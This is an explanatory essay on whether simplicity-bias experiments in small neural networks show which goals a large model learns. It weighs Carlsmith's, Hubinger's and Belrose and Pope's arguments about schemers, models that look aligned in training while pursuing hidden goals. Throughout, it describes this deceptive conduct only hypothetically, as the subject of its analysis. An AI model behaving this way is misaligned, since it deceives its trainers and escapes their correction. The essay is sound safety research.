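# Do simplicity-bias results on small functions tell us which goals a large model learns?

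## Functions, parameters, goals and the scheming dispute

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns when more complicated ones would fit the data equally well. Researchers have measured it most exactly in very small networks, where they can set the network's internal numbers at random millions of times and count which behaviours result. Simple behaviours appear far more often than complicated ones. This finding, together with assumptions close to it, is now part of a dispute in AI safety about *schemers*, which are models that perform well in training as a means to goals their trainers did not intend, and that would act differently given a good opportunity. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimated a chance of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer if used to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans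 and aware of its own situation.

Suppose two models answer every training input identically, and so get the same training score. One, the aligned model, does so because it has the goal its trainers intended. The other has a different long-term goal, and behaves well now because doing so improves its chances of pursuing that goal later. The question is whether a measured preference for simple functions gives any reason to expect one model rather than the other.

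### Functions, parameters and volume

An *input-output function* is the complete table of a network's output for each possible input. The smallest example is a single artificial neuron with one input, x, which is either 0 or 1. The neuron multiplies x by a number w, adds a number b, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise. Its table has two rows, so only four functions are possible.

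The numbers w and b are the neuron's *parameters*. The neuron copies its input when w = 1 and b = −0.5, and also when w = 2 and b = −1. The *parameter-function map* assigns to each setting of the parameters the function it computes, so it assigns "copy" to both of these settings. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) defined the map for learning systems in general and argued that its bias towards simple functions explains why large networks perform well on data they weren't trained on.

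The lopsidedness is a matter of *volume*, the share of parameter space that yields a given function, weighted by the distribution from which the starting parameters come. For the neuron the volumes follow from a little geometry. If w and b each come independently and uniformly from the range −1 to 1, they are:

| Function | Output for 0 | Output for 1 | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
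| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/8 |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Negate | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |

The two constant functions, which are the simplest, take up three quarters of the space. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) write a function's share of the space as P(f), the prior over functions, which is the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute the function f. Their networks take seven yes-or-no inputs, so 2^128 functions are possible, and the simple ones again have much larger volumes.

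Almost any change to a language model's parameters slightly shifts some output probability, so it is too strict to group together only parameter settings that compute exactly the same function. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead measured the neighbourhood of surrounding parameter settings whose outputs stay, on average, within a small fixed distance of the trained model's. For Pythia 31M, a very small language model, they estimated that a random draw would land in that neighbourhood with a probability of about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

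The usual way to train a model is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce error instead of drawing them at random. Volumes matter for trained models only if SGD tends to end up in high-volume regions of parameter space, an idea called the volume hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose think its strictest form, in which training samples solutions exactly as Bayesian inference would, is probably false for real networks. They defend a looser form, in which volume governs which of several separate low-error regions training reaches.

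*Inductive bias* is the broader term for whatever makes a learning process more likely to reach one solution than another when both fit the training data. If the neuron's only training example is input 1 with output 1, "always 1" and "copy" both fit. They differ only on input 0, which isn't in the training data. Training that simply drew parameters at random until some fit the example would produce "always 1" three times in four.

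Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives a more realistic case. A network is trained to sort blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped. It could sort by shape or colour, and in Hubinger's account it reliably sorts by colour. A commenter on Hubinger's talk objected that a related tendency, sorting images by texture, comes from the data, because the usual practice of randomly cropping training images destroys shapes but leaves textures intact. Hubinger answered that data and bias are both essential and that neither alone determines what a network learns. That seems right, and it means that a preference measured without training data cannot by itself show what a network will learn.

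### What counts as a goal

A *goal* here is something that explains behaviour across situations. For example, a mouse that goes left when the cheese is on the left, and right when it is on the right, has the goal of getting cheese. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that an observer may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict it. The score is how much better, on a logarithmic scale, we predict the mouse's behaviour by assuming it is after the cheese than by assuming it moves at random. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses a side at random scores zero.

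*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies conceptual and technical problems in this measure and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Even if one accepts the measure, an observer who sees only training behaviour can ascribe the intended goal to a schemer and predict its behaviour perfectly. The ascription fails only when the observer also considers situations where the schemer could gain by misbehaving. So the aligned model and the schemer compute different input-output functions, but these differ only on inputs that training does not contain.

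### Functions, mechanisms and goals can each be simple

A *function* is simple if a short description can reproduce its table of outputs. Mingard and colleagues write the 128 outputs of a seven-input function as a string of zeros and ones, then use Lempel-Ziv compression to estimate the length of the shortest description. A string of 128 zeros, for example, compresses to almost nothing. The estimate doesn't depend on how the network computes the outputs.

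A *mechanism* is the procedure by which the network gets from input to output, and one function can have many. For example, XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed 56 formulas that compute XOR from AND, OR and NOT within a fixed depth. They also trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and searched it exhaustively, finding 85 sub-networks that each reproduced the function perfectly. On average, each sub-network could be interpreted gate by gate in more than 500 consistent ways. Some of this variety reflects how loosely current methods identify a mechanism, but it also means that knowing the function is very far from knowing the mechanism.

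Networks that do arithmetic give a cleaner example. *Modular addition* is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks learn at least two different procedures for this task, and that a network's width and the strength of its attention mechanism affect which one it learns. A later analysis, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), finds that both are versions of a single algorithm when described abstractly enough. So whether two networks share a mechanism, and which mechanism is simpler, both depend partly on the level of description.

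Carlsmith distinguishes two measures of a mechanism's simplicity. The first, which Hubinger uses, is the length of the program that would result from rewriting the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language. The second is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith also warns against using "simpler" to mean only "more probable beforehand", because the claim that simpler things are more probable then becomes true by definition.

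A *goal* is simple if it takes little to specify. "Get gold coins" is presumably simpler than "follow instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way". But a simpler goal can require a more complex mechanism, and with schemers it plausibly does. A schemer may have a very simple goal, yet it needs extra machinery to work out that good behaviour serves that goal and to recognise when it no longer does. Hubinger treats a model's complexity as the sum of its knowledge of the world, its procedure for choosing actions and its goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between the aligned model and the schemer. Carlsmith doubts that the rest would stay equal, because the schemer needs this extra machinery.

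The experiments on small networks rank functions. Drawing a conclusion about goals requires inferring the mechanism from the function and then the goal from the mechanism, and either step could change the ranking.

### The counting argument

The most basic argument for expecting schemers is based on the number of goals a schemer could have, not on simplicity. Carlsmith illustrates it with a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within an episode, the period over which training pressures the model to optimize. An aligned model has to value gold coins within the episode. Other models that do well without scheming need goals nearly as specific, either the reward itself or something very closely correlated with gold coins. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, provided that playing along in training is a good way to pursue it. More goals are therefore compatible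 with scheming than with the alternatives. In the *strict* counting argument, this alone is the reason to think that, other things equal, SGD will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith does not endorse that inference. It requires SGD to be about equally likely to find each model that performs well, and schemers differ from other models in ways that might affect which ones SGD finds. Similarly, a town having ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one is weak evidence about where Bob ate on Saturday, because he may prefer Mexican food. Selection can also outweigh a large difference in numbers. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps would then cancel the advantage, and a large training run has far more.

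Carlsmith does endorse the *hazy* counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He calls this version "unprincipled and informal" but says it is the one that persuades him. The argument still depends partly on how many goals would lead to scheming. A model might also behave well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but hardly anyone would give that possibility weight on the same grounds, because it is only one peculiar motive. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both versions, arguing that similar reasoning would wrongly imply that networks memorise their training data and fail on everything else.

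In a footnote, Carlsmith grants that goals have no natural count and that the counting argument really needs a measure over the space of possible goals. Volume in parameter space is one such measure. A bare count would be misleading even for the neuron, where "always 1" and "copy" each count as one function but "always 1" is three times as probable. However, the experiments only supply volumes for functions on small input spaces. To make the counting argument rigorous using volume, we would need to know what share of the parameter settings that do well in training would make a large model a schemer.

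### Where inductive bias enters

Training data cannot distinguish between models that agree on all of it. Hubinger applies this to schemers, arguing that a schemer behaves like an aligned model in training because it is trying to look aligned, so only the inductive biases of the training process can determine which of the two results. In the Bayesian version of the argument, the data's contribution cancels whenever two functions fit the data equally well.

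An exact tie is an idealisation, though. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways in which simplicity could matter. First, a simpler mechanism might free parameters for other uses and so earn more reward, which would break the tie. The extra reasoning that scheming requires might also break it by reducing a schemer's reward. Second, SGD might favour simple solutions apart from any effect on reward. The small-network results bear on this second possibility, since drawing parameters at random involves no reward. Carlsmith cites similar results to support it, without having examined them in depth, but finds the first possibility more convincing.

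The path of training could also matter. If chance events early in a run determine which goal a model learns, an overall preference for simple functions is a poor guide to that goal. Hubinger takes this possibility seriously but leans slightly towards thinking that similar runs converge on the same simple solution, partly because earlier work by Mingard and others found that SGD and random sampling reached particular functions with similar probabilities.

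Belrose and Pope argue that the known biases of neural networks make scheming less likely, because networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, and a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. Hubinger argues that a bias towards simplicity makes scheming more likely, because a schemer can have whichever suitable long-term goal is simplest to specify, while an aligned model must have the intended one. The third view is that the results support neither side, because a preference for simple functions over complicated ones does not establish how a large model reasons or what it would do on inputs that were not in its training.

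## What experiments on small networks and small input spaces found

All three views depend on what the experiments measured. The measurements are most complete for networks with very few possible inputs, less complete for image classifiers, and very sparse for language models.

### Seven-input networks drawn at random

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and one yes-or-no output. The hidden neurons are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The seven inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, and a function assigns a yes or no to each, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The network is large enough to compute almost all of them.

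Suppose such a network trains on 64 of the 128 inputs until it gets them all right. The training data doesn't determine the outputs for the other 64 inputs, so 2^64 functions, about 1.8 × 10^19, fit it perfectly. Only one of them is right on all 128 inputs. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would, on average, get half of the unseen inputs right.

To find out which functions the network is most likely to compute before any training, the researchers drew its parameters at random, ran it on all 128 inputs and recorded the resulting string of zeros and ones. They repeated this between 10 million and 10 billion times, depending on the distribution they drew from. A function's share of the draws estimates P(f). Some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not happen even in 10 billion draws if all functions were equally likely. Gaussian and uniform distributions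 of several widths gave nearly the same curve.

Sampling cannot detect a function much rarer than one in 10 billion, so the observed range of probabilities was as wide as the number of draws allowed. To estimate the rest, Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least common and found that the function at rank r had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. By this formula, the millionth most common function turns up about once in 90 million draws. Extrapolating the formula to the last of the 2^128 functions gives a range of 39 orders of magnitude, of which the draws cover roughly the top ten.

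The common functions were simple, and none scored high on the main measure, Lempel-Ziv complexity. This measure counts how many new "words" a compression program needs as it reads through the 128 outputs. The version used here averages the counts from reading forwards and backwards, then multiplies by 7, the base-2 logarithm of 128. A constant function scores 7 by definition. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, also correlated with probability, although the measures did not always agree. The Lempel-Ziv score also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function, and critics have objected to discrete measures of this kind.

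### The Levin bound

The researchers had expected this pattern because of a result in algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly one can describe things. Their version of it is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of the function, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. The formula sets a ceiling on how probable a function can be. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling.

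The original result concerns a universal computer, one that can run any program, fed with coin flips instead of a program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program of L bits is 1 in 2^L. So a function whose shortest program has K(f) bits must appear with a probability of at least 2^(−K(f)), because that one program already contributes this much. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the function cannot appear much more often than that. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, gives both halves together:

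2^(−K(f)) ≤ P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c),

where c depends on the computer but not on f.

The upper half is less obvious, but we can see why something like it should hold for any machine with a short description by ranking the machine's possible outputs by probability. An output with probability 1/1000 can have at most 999 others ranked above it, so a description of the machine plus a number of about ten bits is enough to identify it. In general, an output with probability P needs only about log2(1/P) bits beyond the description of the machine, so a very probable output has a short description.

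In a neural network, the random parameters correspond to the coin flips and the function corresponds to the output. The bound requires that the rule mapping parameters to functions is simple and nonlinear, that there are many more parameter settings than functions, and that the rule does not mostly produce random-looking functions. These conditions seem to hold for ordinary networks, although Valle Pérez and colleagues call the last one the least understood.

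Strictly, the theorem applies to discrete inputs, such as coin flips, but a network's parameters are real numbers. Valle Pérez and colleagues say in a footnote that one can always round the parameters without loss of generality. That seems reasonable, since any computer rounds them anyway. But the bound then describes the rounded network, and the theory estimates the constants only roughly.

The bound has other gaps that matter more. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) points out that the only rigorous version uses the true length of the shortest program, which no algorithm can compute in general, and applies only when that length is large enough. Why the bound works so well for small systems and with Lempel-Ziv complexity is not fully understood. The paper also notes that the bound doesn't show that a network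 has any bias, only that a bias, if there is one, will favour simplicity. A network that made all 2^128 functions equally likely would also satisfy it. And because the bound sets only an upper limit on each function's probability, a particular simple function can still be very rare.

### A network simple enough for a proof

To show that a bias exists, Mingard and colleagues analysed the perceptron, a single neuron like the earlier example but with several inputs, each with its own weight. Their version leaves out the added number b, so it outputs 1 whenever the weighted inputs add up to more than zero.

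Let t be the number of input combinations for which the perceptron outputs 1. They proved that if each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the signs of the others, then t is equally likely to take every value from 0 to 2^n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. The case of two inputs shows why. Suppose that the first weight is larger in size than the second:

| First weight | Second weight | Inputs that give 1 | t |
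|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | None | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 01 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 10, 11 | 2 |
| Positive | Positive | 01, 10, 11 | 3 |

Each combination of signs has probability 1/4 and gives a different t. The proof extends this argument to any number of inputs and weights of any size.

With seven inputs, each value of t has a probability of 1/128. Only the function that always outputs 0 has t = 0, so it gets the full 1/128. The perceptron can compute seven functions with t = 1, and they share 1/128, an average of 1/896 each. Near t = 64, many more functions share 1/128. Individual functions that nearly always give the same answer, which Mingard and colleagues call low in *entropy*, are therefore much more probable on average than functions that give each answer about half the time. Mingard and colleagues also proved that, for very wide networks, adding layers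 of ReLUs makes this effect stronger.

Low entropy is only one kind of simplicity. "Copy the first input" is about as simple as a function can be, yet it has the highest possible entropy because it outputs 1 for exactly half of all inputs. Among functions with the same t, the researchers often found a further preference for compressible ones, but its strength depended on whether the weights were drawn from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution. The part of the bias that has been proved in general is a preference for functions that give the same answer on almost every input, which is quite far from what one would call a simple goal.

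### Weakening the bias

ReLU networks have the simplicity bias however wide the distribution their parameters are drawn from. This makes it hard to show that they perform well on unseen inputs because of the bias and not some other property. Mingard, Rees and colleagues got around this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 paper, by using *tanh* neurons, which squash any number into the range from −1 to 1.

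A deep tanh network whose random starting weights are small is in the *ordered* regime, where similar inputs look more and more alike as they pass through the layers. Large starting weights put it in the *chaotic* regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The experiments used ten-layer networks and varied the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8.

At a setting of 1, the network's prior was similar to that of a ReLU network. At 8, the preference for simple functions was weaker, but the simplest functions were still an estimated 10^25 times more probable than the average function. Yet after training, the network set to 8 did much worse on simple tasks than the network set to 1.

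The explanation is that the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to give a function of any complexity. If the probability falls only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity K have a combined weight of 2^(K/2), so a random draw will usually give a complex function. The measured distribution over complexity was nearly flat for the first network and heavily tilted towards complex functions for the second. This matters for the scheming dispute because a network could be much more likely to learn any given simple solution than any given complicated one, and still learn a complicated one almost every time.

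The researchers trained both networks to zero error on 64 inputs and tested them on the remaining 64. The first network made far fewer mistakes than the second when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The first network typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the second typically learned more complex ones.

The researchers could also predict the complexity of the learned function without training a network. A function that is wrong on 5% of inputs fits 64 randomly chosen training examples with probability of about 0.95^64, or 4%. For one that is wrong on 25% of inputs, the probability is about 1 in 100 million. Multiplying these probabilities by the prior over complexity gave predictions that matched the main trends across 1,000 training runs, for both networks and for targets of different complexity.

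These runs used a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong, because Valle Pérez and colleagues had found that plain SGD often failed to fit such functions even after many thousands of steps. Larger starting weights change the path of training as well as the prior, so the experiment does not completely isolate the prior. It is still the best evidence that the prior affects what a trained network learns, because the researchers changed the prior and the results changed as they had predicted.

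### Zipf's law and the parity problem

The formula that fitted the first experiment, in which a function's probability is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, is called *Zipf's law*. Mingard reports the same pattern in fully connected and convolutional networks, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) and several other learning systems. Each function sorted a fixed set of 20 or 100 inputs into two classes. Twenty inputs allow only about a million functions, so 100 million random draws could show nearly the whole curve. The law held except for the few most common functions and the very rarest. With 100 inputs there are about 10^30 functions, so the claim that the law holds for most of them is again an extrapolation.

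Zipf's law follows from the same cancellation as before. If about 2^K functions are at least as simple as a function of complexity K, that function's rank is about 2^K. If its probability is about 2^(−K), its probability times its rank is roughly constant.

Mingard argues that a very flexible learner can do well only if its prior has about this shape. Suppose a function's probability is proportional to 1/rank^α. If α is below 1, the learner's error on new inputs stays above a fixed floor, however many inputs there are. For example, with α = 1/2 and training on half of all inputs, his formula gives a floor of about 29%, even if the prior ranks the functions most similar to the target first. If α is above 1, the learner can fail to fit its training data for many target functions.

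But the law describes only the shape of the curve, not which functions are at the top. The ranking of the functions differed between architectures, and Mingard shows that even a prior that ignores the structure of the inputs can follow the law. So learning that a large model's prior is Zipf-shaped would not tell us whether it gives a schemer a higher probability than an aligned model.

The parity function shows how much depends on the measure of simplicity. It outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, so it takes one sentence to explain and a very short program to compute. Mingard studied it in a small network whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Every such network corresponds to a logical formula made of clauses joined by "or", such as "(A and not B) or (C and D)". The complexity of a function is then the number of terms in its shortest such formula. For parity on k inputs, this is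 k × 2^(k−1), which is 32 for four inputs and 448 for seven.

Mingard trained the seven-input network on up to 96 of the 128 input combinations. It eventually learned parities of up to four of the inputs. On parities of six or seven it never did better than chance, and for the parity of all seven, it did worse with more training data. More data might mislead it because changing any single input changes the parity, so the combinations most similar to an unseen one all have the opposite answer. *Weight decay*, a technique that penalises large weights, helped with the smaller parities. With it, the network found the shortest formula for the parity of four inputs, but weight decay could not overcome the prior for parities of six or seven.

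Parity is very simple when measured by program length, the measure Hubinger applies to a model's algorithm, but it is one of the hardest functions for this network. Parity may well be easier for other architectures, which is further reason that we need to know what is simple for a particular network before predicting what it will learn. We cannot tell from the length of an English description of scheming whether it is more like a constant function or more like parity.

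### Image classifiers

An image classifier has too many inputs to list, since even a 28-by-28 grid of black-or-white pixels allows 2^784 images. Researchers therefore choose a limited set of images and treat the network's labels for that set as its function.

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew the parameters of a four-layer convolutional network at random 250 times and used each resulting network to label 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They estimated how probable each set of labels was and measured its complexity by the fraction of images for which a small change to the image would change the label. The more probable sets of labels were simpler.

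That result concerns untrained networks. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) asked whether training follows the same preference. They compared the probability that training from a random start ends in a particular function with the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute that function, counting only draws that fit the training data. The second is the probability with which a *Bayesian sampler* would produce the function after updating the prior P(f) on the training data.

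In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell even digits from odd ones using 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The researchers identified the function it learned by its labels on 100 held-out images, so two networks that agreed on those images counted as having learned the same function, even if they differed on others. There are 2^100 possible functions under this definition, about 1.3 × 10^30.

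They estimated the first probability by training the network a million times and counting how often each function appeared. They could not estimate the second by counting random draws of the parameters, because almost no draw would label 10,000 training images correctly, so they used a *Gaussian process*. When a network is extremely wide and its parameters are random, its outputs for any set of images follow a joint normal distribution, and the architecture determines how strongly the outputs for any two images are correlated. For example, a random network tends to give similar outputs for images that look alike. One can then fix the outputs for the training images at the correct labels and calculate the distribution of outputs for the held-out images.

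Training the networks and sampling from the Gaussian process gave closely matching results. Both methods found the same 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the total probability under each method. The probabilities of these functions usually differed between the methods by less than a factor of ten, whereas the average function had a probability of about 1 in 10^30. On average, the trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the held-out images and the Gaussian process mislabelled 1.61%.

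The researchers found a similar, though sometimes looser, match for images of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements of the upper atmosphere, and for several variants of SGD. They concluded that the bias present before training is the main reason networks perform well on new data, and that the training method makes a smaller difference. Their informal explanation is that training probably also finds a function much more easily when its volume is enormously larger, even though training moves downhill step by step and does not sample at random.

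If this explanation is right, the match should fail when functions differ less in probability. The researchers made these differences much smaller by replacing 20% of the training labels with random ones. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's samples but only 24.3% of the training runs, so most runs ended in functions that never appeared among the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues think that volume dominates only when differences in volume are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects training. If a schemer and an aligned model had similar volumes, other features of training might determine which one training produces.

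The close match also covers only functions common enough to appear in the samples. The researchers could calculate Bayesian probabilities for functions that make many mistakes, but could only conjecture that training would be equally unlikely to produce them.

The tanh result also held for images. When Mingard and colleagues gave networks larger starting weights or more layers in the chaotic regime, the networks made more errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The researchers could not repeat the full Bayesian prediction for networks this large, so the claim that the same principle applies depends on the similarity of the results.

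### When training changes the features

The Gaussian process describes a network whose hidden layers effectively stay as they were at the start. These layers supply a fixed set of features, and training only adjusts how much weight each one gets. In *feature learning*, training changes the features themselves. For instance, a network trained on photographs might develop detectors for fur or wheels.

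The 2021 comparison used wide networks, where the Gaussian process is a good approximation. In his thesis, Mingard concludes that SGD approximates Bayesian inference for wide networks, but that this approximation fails when they learn features. He points to weight decay as one way this can happen. If training moves the weights far from their initial values, it can introduce a bias absent from the initial prior, as it did in the parity experiment.

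Valle Pérez and colleagues had found an early hint of this. The weights of their trained networks had a variance about ten times smaller than the variances they had used for the Gaussian process. The researchers suggested that SGD might favour good solutions more strongly than random sampling does.

Large language models learn features extensively. Mingard and colleagues have done the most to show the importance of the prior, the simplicity bias a network has before training, but they do not claim that it explains what large language models learn. They write that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from additional biases that the training method introduces.

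### Language models

Sampling is infeasible for a language model, as the estimate for Pythia 31M showed. Scherlis and Belrose instead measure the volume of the neighbourhood around a trained model's parameters. They move away from the parameters in random directions and calculate the volume from the distance to the neighbourhood's edge in each direction.

Volume is hard to estimate in millions of dimensions because almost all of it can lie in a few directions that a random search is very unlikely to find. Scherlis and Belrose found that earlier methods underestimated volumes by millions of orders of magnitude. Their own method uses gradient information to search in better directions, which reduces the error but does not eliminate it. They found that the region around a language model shrinks during training, and that networks that perform badly on new data occupy smaller regions than networks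 that perform well. The second finding is what we would expect if volume helps determine what networks learn.

Later work at EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's group, gives less support to this idea. It started from *Neural Redshift*, a 2024 paper by Teney and colleagues on networks with random weights. The paper found that the preference for simple functions depends on components such as ReLUs and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, and that other choices can produce a preference for complex functions. Transformers get these tendencies from their components. The EleutherAI researchers looked for the same pattern using local volume and did not find it. They also found that volume predicted learning poorly.

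The local method's poor record doesn't refute the results from small networks, because drawing parameters at random measures a function's total volume, while the local method measures only the region around one solution. A function could have a large total volume spread over many small regions. But of the two, only the local method can be used on language models, so its poor record leaves little direct evidence that volume determines what they learn. None of these studies compared two language models that behave alike in training but have different goals.

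## The case that simplicity bias makes scheming unlikely

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's estimate is 25%, and although it covers a narrower class of models, the gap is still very large. Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument is worthless, because the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary networks, and that the known inductive biases of networks make schemers less likely. Their case against the counting argument is much better supported than their claims about inductive bias.

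### A counting argument for overfitting

A network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. Belrose and Pope parody the counting argument by applying it to overfitting. A network that performs well on new inputs has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on inputs it hasn't seen. There are therefore more ways to overfit, so by the counting argument's logic, we should expect SGD to produce a network that overfits, other things equal.

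Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. Each number can be anything from 0 to 9,999, so there are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function assigns one of these sums to every pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or about 10^430,100,828. Writing down one of them would take about 179 megabytes.

The training set contained 992 problems. Functions that get all of these right can still give any answer to the other 99,999,008, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them is addition. A function picked at random from this set would get about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of the functions would get more than half of the remaining problems right, but the answer was too small for their software to represent. A standard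 approximation gives roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000.

Yet networks trained on this problem do get new sums right. The counting argument also wrongly implies that wider networks should do worse, because they can compute more functions, most of which fail on new inputs. In practice, wider networks usually do better and never do worse, if engineers adjust the starting weights and the learning rate to suit the width.

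The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the seven-input networks, which did well on simple targets because simple functions occupy far larger volumes of parameter space. So the parody is a good objection to the strict counting argument, which Carlsmith had already declined to endorse.

Belrose and Pope think the hazy version fails too, and they parody it in the same way: there seem to be lots of ways to overfit and still do well in training, so the possibility of overfitting deserves substantial weight. This parody is less convincing. Before anyone had trained large networks, it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously on these grounds, and many researchers did, until evidence from trained networks changed their minds. The hazy argument for scheming is only meant to hold until someone gives a good reason to think that training avoids schemers, so the question is whether anyone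 has.

### Networks trained to fail

Networks can represent functions that overfit, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why networks avoid overfitting. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by training networks on a "poisoned" objective that rewarded correct answers on the training set and wrong answers on a separate set of examples from the same source. A large enough network can satisfy both parts of the objective, and its wrong answers carry over to test examples that were in neither set.

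On a toy task, separating two classes of points arranged in a spiral, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on test data. The poisoned networks got nearly every training point right but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers repeated the comparison on photographs of house numbers:

| Training | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
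| Ordinary | 100% | 97.1% |
| Poisoned | 100% | 28.2% |

Both networks had the same architecture and the same starting weights. In the spiral task, there were also bad solutions close to the path that SGD took to a good one. The researchers started the poisoned training from points along that path and found a bad solution nearby every time.

Huang and colleagues explain this by volume. Around a good solution, the parameters can change quite a lot before the network starts making mistakes on its training data. Around a bad one, even small changes cause mistakes, because the boundary between the classes runs very close to many training points. The seemingly modest difference in width compounds in high dimensions. In one network they trained, which had 269,722 parameters, a region only 1% wider in every direction would have more than 10^1,100 times the volume. Their measurements used 3,000 random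 directions, and Scherlis and Belrose later found that this kind of search can miss most of a region's volume. The measurements are therefore better evidence that good solutions occupy more volume than of how much more they occupy.

*Exploring the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) reports similar results. Its experiments moved trained networks away from their solutions and then retrained them. Networks at good solutions went straight back. Those that had memorised their data, or that did badly on new data, first moved outward and often changed direction.

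These results give considerable support to Belrose and Pope's argument. They show that training can miss bad solutions almost every time, even when a vast number of them exist very close to where training goes. But a poisoned network is wrong about most new examples of the kind it trained on, whereas a schemer would get those examples right. The explanation for why SGD misses poisoned networks is that their training points lie close to a class boundary, and this explanation may not apply to a schemer.

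### What to count

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule of giving every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The rule works for dice because people make them to land on each face equally often. Someone who applied it to the angle at which a die comes to rest would predict that dice often balance on a corner.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a line drawn at random across a circle, from edge to edge, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. Picking the line's two ends at random gives 1/3. Picking its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle gives 1/4, and picking the midpoint at random along a radius gives 1/2. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the line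 is drawn, and the post argues that the same is true of questions about a goal drawn "at random" from all possible goals.

In the discussion below the post, its author adds an example from biology. Hardly any of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Yet evolution produced many intelligent animals with legs. The author still treats counting arguments as some evidence, which weakens as the thing counted gets further from how training works, while Belrose and Pope treat them as no evidence.

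Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had himself written two papers that relied on counting arguments, also concluded that the counting argument provides essentially no evidence for scheming. His diagnosis is narrower than Belrose and Pope's. He thinks the mistake is counting functions instead of asking how much of parameter space leads to each kind of behaviour. He adds that he isn't arguing that alignment is easy, and that his claim doesn't cover systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously.

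Hubinger replied that the parody refutes only the counting of functions, and that he never meant to count them. He asked the critics to find the mistake in the following argument. A learner sees some points that lie on a straight line. There is only one way to implement the line, but a program that memorises the points can give any output elsewhere. So there are more memorising programs, and the learner will end up with one.

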